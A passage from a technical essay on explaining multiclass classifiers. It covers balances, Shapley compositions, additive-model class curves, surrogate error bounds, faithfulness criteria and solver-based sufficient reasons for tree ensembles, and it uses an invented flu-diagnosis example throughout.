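In *On the Calibration of Nested Dichotomies for Large Multiclass Tasks*, Leathart, Frank and colleagues (2018) prove a related result for trees with a separately trained model at each branching point. The tree's log-loss on an example (the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the true class) is the sum of the log-losses at each branching point on the path to that class. Reducing the loss at one point therefore reduces the tree's average loss in proportion to the share of examples whose true class is below that point. Improvements near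 the root usually matter most, but small errors along a deep path also add up.

A few-output restriction loses a different kind of information. It gives every dropped class a probability of zero, so D(p‖q) is infinite if the model gives any of them a nonzero probability. The divergence in the other direction, D(q‖p), is finite and equals −log2 R by one of Leinster's lemmas, where R is the model's total probability for the classes kept. Keeping flu, cold and pneumonia gives R = 0.9 and a divergence of 0.152 bits, while keeping only cold and strep throat gives R = 0.3 and 1.737 bits. Readers can't calculate R from the restricted probabilities, so an explanation of this kind ought to report it.

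### Unions and balances

A statement about a group of classes can combine their probabilities in two ways. One is to add them up, which treats the group as a union. The log-odds of viral against bacterial are then 0.847, as in the two-step explanation. This is a true statement about the model's probabilities, but in terms of the logits it is

ln(exp(z_flu) + exp(z_cold)) − ln(exp(z_pneumonia) + exp(z_strep)),

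which is not a weighted sum. The effect of a symptom on it depends on the rest of the patient's condition. Under the same assumption as before, removing the cough lowers these log-odds by 0.453 for this patient. For a patient whose bacterial probability was almost all strep throat, it would lower them by nearly 1, and if it was almost all pneumonia, by nearly 0.

Fitting a new model at each branching point is different from computing the branches of an existing one. Friendly and Fox, in *Nested-dichotomies logistic regression models*, analyse a 1977 Canadian survey of 263 young married women who worked full-time, part-time or not at all outside the home. They fit one model to whether the women worked, and another to whether those who worked did so full-time or part-time. For every extra $1,000 of the husband's income, the odds of working fell by about 4%, and the odds of full-time work among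 those who worked fell by about 10%. Each result is clear on its own, but the two models together generally give different probabilities from a single softmax regression with the same number of parameters, so the tree is exact for its own models but doesn't explain the softmax regression exactly. A different tree would give different probabilities again.

The other way to combine a group is to average its logits. The difference between two such averages is a balance:

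(z_flu + z_cold)/2 − (z_pneumonia + z_strep)/2 = 0.805.

The balance between the viral and bacterial groups equals the logarithm of the ratio of the groups' geometric mean probabilities. It is also the average of the four pairwise log-odds between a viral and a bacterial disease. Because a balance is linear in the logits, attributions to the logits combine linearly into attributions to the balance. The cough, for example, contributes 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for every patient. The K − 1 balances of a complete tree over K classes together preserve the model's output exactly. For the patient's tree, they are 0.805, 0.916 and 0.693, which are enough to recover all the logit differences and therefore all four probabilities.

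But a single balance is not the group's log-odds. Here the balance (0.805) is close to the log-odds (0.847), but one improbable class can make the difference large. If the model gave flu 0.699 and a cold 0.001, and left the other two unchanged, the viral diseases would still have a total probability of 0.7, but the balance would drop to −1.68 and appear to favour the bacterial diseases. According to Greenacre and colleagues, many users, including the inventors of balances, read them as comparisons of group totals, which is clearly incorrect.

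Sensitivity to small classes is sometimes useful. *Learning sparse log-ratios for high-throughput sequencing data*, a paper on measurements of bacteria, notes that sums can miss components that are rare but statistically important. If the probability of a dangerous disease rose from 0.001 to 0.01, its group's total would hardly change, while a balance with that disease and one other on the same side would move by about 1.15. For explaining a classifier, though, the union seems the safer default, because "viral or bacterial?" is a question about totals. A balance needs to be labeled as an average over pairs.

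### Shapley values

The remaining problem is to divide such quantities among the features. In the previous section, the weight of each symptom could depend on the order in which the method considered the symptoms. Shapley values remove this dependence by averaging over all orders. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in game theory in 1953 to divide a group's payoff among its members. In an explanation, the features are the members and the payoff is the change in the model's output.

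To apply them, one needs a value v(S) for each set S of features. The usual choice is the average output when only the features in S are known, minus the average output when none are. For d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φ_i = (1/d!) Σ_π [v(features before i in π, plus i) − v(features before i in π)],

where π runs over all d! possible orders. In words, reveal the features one at a time, record how much the output changes when feature i appears, and average that change over every order.

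The patient has only two symptoms, so there are two orders in which to add them. For simplicity, let v(S) be the naive Bayes log-odds of flu against everything else, given only the symptoms in S. If the fever comes first, it adds 0.288 and the runny nose then adds 0.811. If the runny nose comes first, it adds 0.310 and the fever then adds 0.788. The Shapley values are the averages, 0.538 for the fever and 0.561 for the runny nose. They sum to 1.099, the change in log-odds from −1.099 to 0.

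The usual one-vs-rest approach repeats this for each class, but Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions* that the intermediate results may not be valid probability distributions. The simplex in the title is the set of all valid distributions, in which every probability is positive and the probabilities sum to one. In the patient's case, the problem appears when we add the fever's four Shapley values to the four starting log-odds and convert each result to a probability, which gives the second row of this table.

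| | Flu | Cold | Pneumonia | Strep throat | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any symptom | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| After the fever, one-vs-rest | 0.363 | 0.077 | 0.337 | 0.332 | 1.11 |
| After the fever, Shapley composition | 0.308 | 0.077 | 0.308 | 0.308 | 1 |
| After both symptoms | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 |

The probabilities in the second row sum to 1.11. Flu also ranks above pneumonia and strep throat in that row, even though fever is equally common in all three.

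*Shapley in Context* (2026), which explains classifiers of financial text, attributes probabilities directly. Each feature's contributions to the different classes cancel out, so the probabilities still sum to 1. But the intermediate probabilities can become negative. In the patient's case, the fever would lower the probability of a cold from 0.25 to 0.013. If only 10% of colds caused a fever, instead of 20%, the fever would lower that probability to −0.05.

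One practice is to give each feature a single score by adding up its absolute Shapley values from all the one-vs-rest comparisons. *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026), a paper on naive Bayes classifiers, advises against this because the sum no longer shows which classes a feature favours.

### Shapley compositions

Noé and colleagues keep the averaging over orders but replace ordinary addition with an operation suited to probabilities. To add two distributions, they multiply the probabilities class by class and rescale the products to sum to one. To multiply a distribution by a number, they raise each probability to that power and rescale. The statistician John Aitchison developed these operations for data made of proportions. Adding two distributions this way adds their log-odds between any two classes, and multiplying a distribution by a number multiplies its log-odds by that number.

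A feature's Shapley composition is its average contribution under these operations, and it is a probability distribution. A uniform composition means the feature had no effect. For naive Bayes, with the same simplified v(S), the composition of a symptom is its likelihoods rescaled to sum to 1. The fever's likelihoods of 0.8, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8 become 0.308, 0.077, 0.308 and 0.308, and the runny nose's become 0.313, 0.5, 0.125 and 0.063. Combining both with the uniform starting point gives the model's prediction, and every intermediate result is a valid distribution. The order in which the symptoms are added makes no difference here, even before averaging.

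The main theorem states that Shapley compositions are the only attributions with three properties under Aitchison's operations:

- Linearity: the attributions for a combination of two models are the same combination of their separate attributions.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every set of other features get the same attribution.
- Efficiency: the attributions together take the average prediction to the actual one.

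As stated, these properties are not quite enough. Dividing the total change equally among all features would satisfy all three, even if some features did nothing. The proof also relies on a fourth property, that a feature that never changes the output gets a uniform composition. With this addition, the proof works by breaking v into simple games in which a fixed payoff appears only when every feature in some set T is known. Features outside T get nothing, features inside T share equally by symmetry and efficiency, and linearity combines the simple games into the full answer.

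*Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues, 2026) includes that fourth property explicitly and proves that, for a model with several outputs, any attribution rule with all four properties must treat each output separately. Shapley compositions do this too, since they are ordinary Shapley values for K − 1 log-ratios, computed one at a time. Computing ordinary Shapley values for the K logits, then exponentiating and rescaling, would give the same result, because any amount shared by all the logits cancels. The incoherent row in the table therefore comes from using one-vs-rest log-odds, not from handling the classes separately.

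### The iris and digit examples

Noé and colleagues illustrate the method on a few single predictions, including one by a support vector machine that assigns irises to one of three species from the length and width of their petals and sepals. For a *versicolor* flower, they measure each feature's strength by the length of its composition, which takes all pairs of classes into account and so needs no reference class. Petal width has a strength of 1.27, petal length 1.02, sepal width 0.36 and sepal length 0.28. The two petal measurements push the prediction in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 (1 would mean identical directions).

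They also report that petal length has almost no component in the direction of a second species, *virginica* (0.01), and conclude that it has little influence on that species' probability. This doesn't follow, because the component compares *virginica* with the geometric mean of the other two species and, like a balance, isn't a probability. Suppose all three species start with a probability of one third, and a feature multiplies the odds of *versicolor* against *virginica* by 4 and divides the odds of *setosa*, the third species, against *virginica* by 4. The component for *virginica* is zero, but the probability of *virginica* falls from 0.33 to 0.19.

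With ten classes, the compositions have nine dimensions, too many to plot as a space. For a handwritten-digit classifier, Noé and colleagues build a class tree by clustering the model's predictions and plot two of its nine balances. One compares 0 with 6, and the other compares 1 with 7 and 8. The tree is one of 34,459,425 possible for ten classes, by a formula that Greenacre and colleagues give. The example image is a 2, a digit that neither balance involves, so the plot can't show why the model favoured it. Bar charts and line plots of all ten probabilities are more useful here, because they show that the first feature raises the probability of 2 the most and leaves that of 3 almost unchanged.

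These examples show that the calculation works, but not that people understand the results or that the method beats one-vs-rest Shapley values in practice. Noé and colleagues describe them as proofs of concept. Their estimation algorithm assumes that the features are independent and needs much more computation when there are many. It only approximates the compositions, then adjusts them to add up to the prediction, so the total is right even if the shares of individual features are wrong.

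## Where splitting misrepresents the model

An exact split can still mislead a reader. The log-odds of every class against one reference class determine all of the model's probabilities, but a plot of those log-odds can give a false impression of how a feature affects each class. In *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2019) found this problem in additive models, which many people choose because they are easy to read.

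### Class curves in additive models

In a generalized additive model, each feature contributes separately to each class's logit, and the logit is the sum of the contributions:

F_k(x) = f_1k(x_1) + … + f_dk(x_d).

The shape function f_ik is a curve that shows how much feature i adds to the logit of class k at each value of the feature. With two classes, one curve per feature is enough, and the predicted probability rises and falls with it. In a model of the risk of dying from pneumonia, the curve for age is flat from 18 to 50, rises slowly until 67 and then climbs quickly until 90. It also jumps at 67, soon after the usual retirement age, which might lead a doctor to look for a hidden cause.

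With more classes, the probability of each class depends on the curves of all of them. For a small change in feature i,

slope of ln p_k = slope of f_ik − Σ_j p_j · (slope of f_ij).

A class's curve can therefore rise while its probability falls, if the curves of more likely classes rise faster. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with six toy models, each with three classes and one feature. The curves all rise in one model, all fall in another, move in different directions in a third, and oscillate in a fourth. Yet all six models make identical predictions, in which the probability of class A rises steadily and the probabilities of B and C fall. An expert who saw only the third model's curves would probably conclude that B also becomes more likely.

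The same thing happened with real data on all live births in the United States in 2011. The model had 12 classes: alive, the ten leading causes of death, and all other causes. The usual way to plot such a model is to subtract the curve of a base class, here "alive", from the others. Each remaining curve then shows the log-odds of one cause of death against survival. All 11 curves fell as birthweight rose from 0 to 3,000 grams, and as the Apgar score, a rating of a newborn's condition from 0 to 10, rose from 0 to 9. A medical expert found these plots misleading and asked why the risk didn't differ more by cause.

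After Zhang and colleagues corrected the curves, the pattern of risk differed a great deal between causes of death. Low birthweight raised the risk of sudden unexpected death only slightly, and the smallest babies were less likely than others to die in an accident. The risk of death from congenital malformations was highest at a birthweight of 1.5 kilograms. Deaths from respiratory distress, circulatory problems and haemorrhage were most likely at Apgar scores of 3 to 4, not at the lowest scores.

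The original plots hid these patterns because survival also depends on birthweight. Suppose a baby of normal weight has a probability of 0.0002 of dying in an accident and 0.995 of surviving, and a very small baby has probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.3. The probability of accidental death halves, but its log-odds against survival rise by 0.51. The plot correctly compares accidental death with survival, but it is misleading for anyone who wants to know how likely accidental death is.

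Zhang and colleagues propose two axioms for readable curves. Monotonicity requires that, at each feature value, a class's curve never slope in the opposite direction to the class's log-probability, averaged over the data points with that value. Smoothness requires choosing, from all the curves that give the same predictions, those with the smallest total of squared slopes and jumps, so that any remaining jump is real.

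For each feature, their repair adds the same function to every class's curve. This doesn't change the predictions, because it shifts all the logits equally. The algorithm first subtracts the average slope of the classes' curves, which makes them as smooth as possible, and then shifts them just enough to correct any wrong signs. A suitable shift always exists because the slopes of the curves are in the same order as the slopes of the log-probabilities.

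For the patient, subtracting the average of 0.75 changes the cough's contributions from 1 to 0.25 for flu, cold and pneumonia, and from 0 to −0.75 for strep throat. The cough now correctly counts against strep throat, since it lowers that disease's probability from 0.23 to 0.10.

Repaired curves can still misrepresent the model, because the monotonicity axiom allows a curve to be flat where the probability is changing. For example, suppose three classes have slopes of 3, 2 and 0 and probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. The repaired slopes are 1, 0 and −2, so the middle class's curve is flat although its probability is falling. The axiom also applies to averages, so a curve can be wrong for an individual infant. Medical experts confirmed that the repaired curves fit what they knew, but Zhang and colleagues did not test whether people read them more accurately.

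### How errors add up

The curves above are exact, but many explanations rely on surrogates that only approximate the model's answers. Suppose a class tree has a surrogate at each branching point, and each surrogate agrees with the model on 99% of the inputs that reach it. On a ten-step path, each surrogate disagrees with the model on at most 1% of inputs, so all ten agree with it on at least 100% − 10 × 1% = 90% of inputs. This is the union bound, and it holds whether or not the errors tend to fall on the same inputs. If the errors were independent, the figure would be 0.99^10, or about 90.4%.

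For 1,000 one-vs-rest surrogates, the same calculation gives 100% − 1,000 × 1% = −900%, which is not a useful lower bound. The share of inputs on which all 1,000 surrogates are correct could be anywhere from 0 to 99%.

Explaining a prediction with only the winning class's surrogate can still misrepresent the model, even if that surrogate agrees with the model on nearly every input. If the model predicts 1,000 classes equally often, a surrogate that always answers "no" agrees with it on 99.9% of inputs but is wrong whenever its class wins. At each split in a balanced tree, a constant answer would agree with the model only about half the time, so 99% agreement is much stronger evidence that the surrogate matches it.

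Errors in probabilities also build up. If every branch probability on a ten-step path is 1% too low, the product is 9.6% too low. Leathart and colleagues observed a similar effect in a tree for 1,000 object classes. Each branching point had its own logistic regression model, and each model was well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities matched how often it was right. When the researchers cut the tree off at increasing depths, the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew roughly in proportion to depth.

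A correction with two parameters per class made the gap much smaller and raised accuracy from 27.4% to 33.1%. But it adjusts the final class probabilities, so they no longer equal the product of the probabilities along the path, and the path explains only the uncorrected tree.

### What the theorems about training cover

Researchers have proved limits on how much errors in two-class parts can affect a classifier trained from them. For one-vs-rest with k classes, an average error of ε on the yes-or-no questions implies an error of at most (k − 1)ε on the final class, according to *Learning Reductions that Really Work* (Beygelzimer, Daumé and colleagues, 2015). The 1,000 surrogates that always answer "no" reach this limit exactly. Each is wrong on 0.1% of inputs, and a random guess among 1,000 tied classes is wrong 99.9% of the time. Training that favours "yes" answers lowers the factor to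 about k/2, because a false "yes" usually leaves a choice between two classes, while a false "no" leaves a guess among all of them.

Allwein and colleagues prove a more general bound. If a split has ℓ questions, and the codewords of any two classes are at least a distance ρ apart, the error on the training examples is at most

(ℓ/ρ) · (average loss on the questions) / (loss of an undecided answer).

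The ratio ℓ/ρ is k/2 for one-vs-rest, but only about 2 for pairwise comparisons and random binary codes, however many classes there are. The low ratio is less reassuring for pairwise comparisons, because each one ignores inputs from all other classes and the bound counts those inputs as undecided. With five or more classes, the bound exceeds 100% even if every comparison separates its own two classes perfectly.

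These results hold for any labelling of the inputs, so they also apply to surrogates, with the model's predicted class in place of the true label. The table shows what 99% agreement on each question guarantees for 1,000 classes.

| Split | Answers needed to settle the class | Guaranteed agreement on the class |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced class tree | about 10 | 90% |
| Tree that splits off one class at a time | up to 999 | none |
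| One-vs-rest | 1,000 | none |
| Pairwise comparison | 999 | none |
| Random binary code | most of them | about 96% |

Random codes have the best guarantee because a few wrong answers don't change which codeword is closest. This helps prediction much more than explanation. With Dietterich and Bakiri's 15-question code for digits, a system could give three wrong answers and still output the right digit, but a reader would see three false statements about the model. The theorems cover only the final class, not the intermediate answers or the features behind them.

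The bounds in the table are also worst-case bounds. Rifkin and Klautau found that well-tuned one-vs-rest classifiers are as accurate as other schemes, which suggests that good surrogates may do much better than the table implies. It makes sense to measure how often the combined surrogates agree with the model rather than rely on a bound.

Following the likelier branch at each point can lead to the wrong class even when every answer is correct. *Error-Correcting Tournaments* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Ravikumar, 2009) proves that this happens for some probabilities in any two-way tree with three or more classes. Suppose a model gives a patient a probability of 0.4 for pneumonia, 0.3 for flu and 0.3 for a cold. If the first decision is whether the disease is viral, the viral branch has a total probability of 0.6, so following it rules out pneumonia, the model's actual prediction.

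This affects explanations because the answers here come from the model's own probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities along each path would recover the right class. The stepwise method of Alvarez-Melis and colleagues always keeps the predicted class, but its first step for this patient would have log-odds of −0.41, so it would keep a group to which the model gives a lower probability than the one it drops. One-vs-rest also fails on this patient, because no disease has a probability above one half and every yes-or-no answer is therefore "no".

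One remedy, from the tournament paper, is a knockout in which classes meet in pairs and the winners advance. If a separately trained model decides each match, the knockout's excess error is at most the number of rounds times the average excess error per match. A more elaborate tournament limits the excess error to 5.5 times that average, regardless of the number of classes. An explanation that compares the model's own logits doesn't need this protection, because the class with the highest logit wins every match.

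### Different trees, different accounts

Even without errors, the choice of tree affects which features seem to matter. The earlier explanation of the patient's flu diagnosis separated viral from bacterial diseases. One could instead separate flu and pneumonia, which can affect the lungs, from a cold and strep throat. With the same invented likelihoods, the two trees give the following weights of evidence.

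| Tree | Comparison | Fever | Runny nose, given the fever | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By type of infection | Flu or cold, against pneumonia or strep throat | −0.470 | 1.317 | 0.847 |
| | Flu against cold | 1.386 | −0.470 | 0.916 |
| By part of the body | Flu or pneumonia, against cold or strep throat | 0.470 | 0.377 | 0.847 |
| | Flu against pneumonia | 0 | 0.916 | 0.916 |

In the first tree, the fever is evidence against the group that contains flu, and then becomes the main reason to prefer flu to a cold. In the second, it favours flu's group and then makes no difference to the choice within that group. Both accounts are correct and lead to the model's probability of 0.5. A doctor who saw only one of them could easily mistake it for how the model reached its answer.

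The 15 two-way trees for four classes contain 13 different paths to flu, because the three trees that split off flu first share a path. The 34,459,425 trees for ten classes contain 7,087,261 different paths to any one class. An explanation should therefore include who chose the tree and why.

When each branching point has its own trained model, even the predictions depend on which tree is used. Frank and Kramer (2004), in *Ensembles of Nested Dichotomies for Multi-Class Problems*, argue that there is no reason to trust one tree's estimates more than another's unless something is known about how the classes are related. They therefore averaged the estimates from 20 random trees. With decision trees at the branching points, the average was more accurate than an ordinary multiclass decision tree on 18 of 21 data sets. But the averaged prediction no longer has the single readable path that made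 a tree attractive for explanation.

Choosing the most accurate tree may not reveal the right grouping either. Dix-Matthews and colleagues generated data from known trees and checked whether the candidates most similar to the true tree had the least systematic error. With six classes, the 10% of trees most similar to the true one included 38.3% of the trees in the lowest-error 10%. With ten classes, they included only 8.7%, slightly less than the 10% expected by chance. The ten-class result is far from conclusive because it comes from five true trees and a sample of the possible candidates, but it suggests that accuracy is weak evidence for a particular grouping when there are many classes.

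### New models in place of the original's decisions

The original classifier's probabilities are enough to compute any two-class decision, but a new model trained to make the same decision may be unable to make it, or may use different evidence.

Beygelzimer and colleagues (2015) give a simple example with three classes, numbered 1 to 3, and one feature whose value is the class number. A linear model cannot separate class 2 from the other two, because its prediction can change only once as the feature increases, and class 2 is in the middle.

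A softmax classifier with linear logits of 0, 4x − 6 and 8x − 16 identifies all three classes correctly. Its log-odds for class 2 against the rest are −2.0, 1.3 and −2.0 at the three values of x, so the feature clearly affects how it scores class 2. But if the classes are equally common, a new logistic regression trained to separate class 2 from the rest has a slope of zero and gives every input a probability of one third. Someone who used the new model to explain the original would wrongly conclude that the feature is irrelevant to class 2.

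New pairwise models would work in this example, since a linear model can separate any two of the classes. But a new model can also make the opposite mistake and learn to use a feature that the original doesn't use. The explanation can have either problem even when the new model predicts the true labels accurately. A more useful test compares the new model's predictions with the original's for the same decision, ideally on inputs where the two might differ.

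### Matching outputs, different mechanism

Even perfect agreement on ordinary inputs would not show that a surrogate works the way the model does. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrates this with a network that computes the absolute value of each input. The network adds the outputs of two units, one that passes on positive numbers and one that passes on negative numbers with their sign reversed.

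Olah trained a transcoder to imitate this network. A transcoder replaces part of a network and learns to predict that part's outputs from its inputs while keeping as few features active as possible. With random training data, the transcoder found almost exactly the original two-unit solution. Olah then made about 5% of the training examples identical, with the first three inputs set to 1 and the rest to 0. The transcoder developed a new feature that recognised this example and produced the correct output for it.

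The original network has no feature for the repeated example and treats each input separately. Training favoured a transcoder that memorised the example, because handling it then took one active feature instead of three. The transcoder's outputs still fitted the training data, but its mechanism was wrong. Around the repeated example, each of the first three outputs appeared to depend on all three inputs, when it depended on only one. Such a transcoder may also behave differently from the original network on unfamiliar inputs.

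Penalising differences between the two systems' derivatives (how much each output responds to a small change in each input) removed the memorised feature, although some other features remained slightly distorted. Olah describes the work as very preliminary and notes that a transcoder could learn to cheat on this test too. The toy network is not a classifier, but the same risk exists for any surrogate trained on a model's outputs, including one that only distinguishes flu from cold.

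### When tests of faithfulness disagree

The measured cost of a split also depends on the test. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare eight criteria for explanations that score or select input features. They prove that three common ones can rank the same explanations in opposite orders:

- Infidelity measures how far the attributions are from predicting the changes in the model's score when the input changes. Lower is better.
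- Sufficiency measures how much the score falls when only the selected features remain. Lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness measures how much the score falls when the selected features are removed. Higher is better.

Their proof uses a model with four features and a score of 20 for the input. Removing a single feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the two features with the highest attributions count as selected.

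| Attributions to the four features | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each criterion ranks a different explanation highest. The first explanation perfectly matches the effects of removing single features, but its top two features alone preserve almost none of the score. Reducing a task to two classes doesn't remove this conflict, because the score can represent a probability from a two-class model.

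Shanklin and colleagues argue that none of the three results is a measurement error. An explanation can be a claim that certain features are enough for a prediction, that the prediction depends on them, or that it would change by a particular amount without them. The claim must be true for the explanation to be faithful, but which claim to make depends on the explanation's purpose. For example, suppose that a short credit history and high use of credit together raise an applicant's log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

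A Shapley-based method splits the 4-point joint effect equally between its two factors, so a notice with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries instead. But correcting either factor in the joint effect would remove all 4 points, which would help the applicant more than correcting either late payments or inquiries. The notice may therefore be poor advice, even though it divides responsibility sensibly.

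All eight criteria compare the model's scores on different inputs, so none examines its internal mechanism. With many classes, the evaluator also has to choose which score to compare. If an explanation of the flu diagnosis names only the cough, its comprehensiveness is 1 when the score is flu's logit, 0.07 when it is flu's probability, and 0 when it is the log-odds of flu against a cold. The logit result could be any number, since it depends on the shift that all the logits share. A faithfulness score for a split explanation is therefore hard to interpret unless the criterion and the comparison between classes are reported with it.

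## Logical explanations that compare one class with each rival

Many explanation methods check a claim such as "these features are enough for this prediction" on a sample of altered inputs. For some classifiers, software can prove the claim for every possible input. A sufficient reason is a set of features whose current values force the prediction, whatever values the other features take. In symbols, if the model predicts class c for an input v, a set S is sufficient when

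for every input x with x_i = v_i for all i in S, the model predicts c.

A contrastive reason is a set of features that can alter the prediction if their values change while all other features stay the same. Both kinds of reason must be minimal, so a set doesn't count if it would still meet the definition without one of its features.

In the naive Bayes example, the patient has a fever and a runny nose, and the model predicts flu. It would predict strep throat if the patient had only the fever, and a cold if the patient had only the runny nose. The only sufficient reason therefore contains both symptoms, and each symptom by itself is a contrastive reason. *Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2026) explains that every sufficient reason shares at least one feature with every contrastive reason. Otherwise, one could change the prediction without changing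 any of the features that are supposed to guarantee it.

*Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) notes that the proof guarantees only the predicted class, so the model's confidence could fall a long way without breaking the guarantee. The proof also doesn't show how the model reaches its output. Unless someone adds constraints, "every input" includes combinations of values that never occur in reality, so a reason can contain features that no realistic case would need.

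### One check per rival

When the highest score wins, class c wins on an input x exactly when z_c(x) > z_b(x) for each of the K − 1 rivals b (leaving ties aside). For S to be sufficient, this has to hold for every x that matches v on S. "For every input, c beats every rival" means the same as "for every rival, c beats it on every input", so the condition splits into K − 1 separate ones:

max over x matching v on S of [z_b(x) − z_c(x)] < 0, for each rival b.

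Each check compares only c and one rival class. If all K − 1 checks succeed, together they prove that S is sufficient. If one fails, some input matches v on S but the model doesn't assign it to c. Splitting the task this way loses no accuracy, whereas errors can add up across surrogates.

For the patient, a fever alone guarantees that flu beats a cold, with or without a runny nose. It doesn't guarantee that flu beats pneumonia or strep throat. A runny nose alone guarantees that flu beats those two, but not that it beats a cold.

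### Combining the reasons against each rival

The patient's separate reasons, {fever} against a cold and {runny nose} against the other two diseases, together make up the sufficient reason for flu. The union of such reasons is always sufficient. Let S_b be a set that guarantees that c beats rival b, and let U be the union of these sets over all rivals. Any input that matches v on U also matches it on each S_b, so c beats every rival on that input.

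The union U need not be minimal, even if every S_b is. Suppose class a beats rival b if x_1 or x_2 holds, and beats rival c if x_2 holds. Even a linear model can behave this way, for example with scores of 0 for a, 0.5 − x_1 − x_2 for b and 0.5 − x_2 for c. For an input with x_1 = x_2 = 1, {x_1} is a minimal reason against b and {x_2} is a minimal reason against c. Their union is {x_1, x_2}, although {x_2} alone is enough for a to beat both rivals.

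The problem here is the choice of {x_1}, since {x_2} was also available against b. Some choice always gives a minimal union, because any minimal sufficient reason X works against each rival and so contains a minimal reason against each. The union of these reasons is sufficient and lies inside X, so it must be X itself. With many rivals there may be too many combinations to search, so it is easier to take any union and try to remove its features one at a time, repeating the K − 1 checks each time.

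Even a minimal union of pairwise reasons can be long. If the predicted class in a 1,000-class model needs a different feature to beat each rival, every pairwise reason has one feature, but the full reason has 999.

### Solvers for tree ensembles

Most of the practical work on these proofs concerns tree ensembles, which combine many small decision trees. In boosted trees, each class has its own trees. Each tree adds a number to its class's score that depends on which leaf the input reaches, and the model predicts the class with the highest total.

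Ignatiev, Izza and colleagues, in *Using MaxSAT for Efficient Explanations of Tree Ensembles*, give an example with two trees for each of three iris species. For a flower with petals 1.4 cm long, the model predicts *setosa*. The petal length fixes the score of *setosa* at 0.72284 and that of *virginica* at −0.41645. The score of *versicolor* still depends on other measurements, but it can't exceed 0.64125. *Setosa* therefore scores highest whatever the other measurements are, so petal length alone is a sufficient reason for the prediction. It is also a contrastive reason, because changing it alone can change the prediction. If the flower's other measurements stay the same, the trees give *versicolor* for a petal length of 3.5 cm and *virginica* for 5 cm.

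For larger ensembles, a solver has to find the worst case. Ignatiev and colleagues translate the trees into logic, with true-or-false variables for the thresholds and leaves, and rules that link them. A MaxSAT solver then maximises the rival's score minus the winner's by searching for the assignment of these variables that obeys the rules and has the greatest total weight. Only the sign of the maximum matters, so the solver can often stop early.

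The method finds a minimal reason by starting with all the features and trying to drop each in turn. It drops a feature if all K − 1 maxima stay negative without it, and keeps the feature as soon as it finds one rival that can win. With m features, this takes at most m(K − 1) maximisations. Finding the smallest possible reason is harder and needs a different kind of search, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) explains.

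Ignatiev and colleagues tested the method on a laptop, using 21 data sets with 2 to 11 classes and 50 trees per class. An explanation took 3.2 seconds on average and at most 41.8 seconds. An older solver-based method took 16.7 seconds on average and up to 1,482 seconds. Anchor, a popular method that looks for sufficient features by perturbing the input, took 10.2 seconds on average and doesn't guarantee that the features it finds are sufficient. The table lists some of the averages.

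| Data set | Classes | Features | MaxSAT (seconds) | Older solver method (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spambase | 2 | 57 | 10.1 | 42.8 |
| ecoli | 5 | 7 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| segmentation | 7 | 19 | 0.7 | 3.6 |
| pendigits | 10 | 16 | 4.0 | 29.5 |
| vowel | 11 | 13 | 11.9 | 60.5 |
| texture | 11 | 40 | 24.7 | 150.9 |

The slowest single explanation came from spambase, which has only two classes, so the number of rivals is clearly not the only cost.

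In a random forest with majority voting, each tree votes for one class. Izza and colleagues avoid K − 1 separate vote comparisons by letting the solver choose the rival. One comparison covers rivals listed before the winner, which win ties, and another covers those listed after it, which need one more vote than the winner. The proof still covers every rival because it requires that the solver find none that can win. On 31 data sets, again with 2 to 11 classes, the highest average time for any data set was 2.78 seconds.

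That data set, karhunen, has ten classes and 64 features, and its sufficient reasons contained 35.2 features on average. I doubt that many readers could use a list that long, even if it came with a proof.

 The length isn't simply a result of having many classes, since reasons for the two-class sonar data set averaged 36 of 60 features.

Contrastive reasons are usually shorter, and they need only one rival to win. Izza and colleagues prove that the smallest contrastive reason overall is the smallest of those found for each of the K − 1 rivals, because any change that changes the predicted class must let some rival beat the original winner. For forests with weighted votes, these smallest reasons had 1.7 features on average, while merely minimal reasons had 3.3, but the smallest reasons took about five times as long to compute.

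The solver also saves time if it first tries the rivals that have won recently, since the same two or three classes tend to keep winning. For boosted trees on one three-class data set, this cut the average time to find a contrastive reason from 19.4 to 2.6 seconds. One passage in the paper implies that a single negative maximum is enough to prove a prediction safe, but the paper's algorithm correctly requires all K − 1 maxima to be negative.

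A change that lets a rival beat the winner doesn't necessarily make that rival the new prediction. Without the runny nose, the model would score pneumonia above flu, but it would score strep throat higher still. No combination of the two symptoms makes pneumonia the diagnosis. The model predicts pneumonia only if pneumonia beats every other class, so a pairwise check against flu can't show what would lead to that prediction.

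Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Abductive Explanations for Boosted Trees*, give up minimality at first to gain speed. With some features fixed, their method adds up the lowest value each of the winning class's trees can still give, and the highest value each of a rival's trees can still give. If the winner's total is higher than every rival's, the fixed features are sufficient to guarantee the prediction. These totals take linear time to compute, according to documentation from CRIL, the French laboratory that hosts the group's software.

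The totals can be too pessimistic because they are computed as if each tree could reach its worst leaf independently of the others. Suppose that, with the other features fixed, the winner scores 2 if x_1 holds and 0 if it doesn't, while the rival scores 1 if x_1 holds and −1 if it doesn't. The winner is always ahead by 1, so x_1 is irrelevant. But the winner's lowest score (0) is below the rival's highest (1), so the method keeps x_1. A solver can then remove such features, starting from the method's shortened list.

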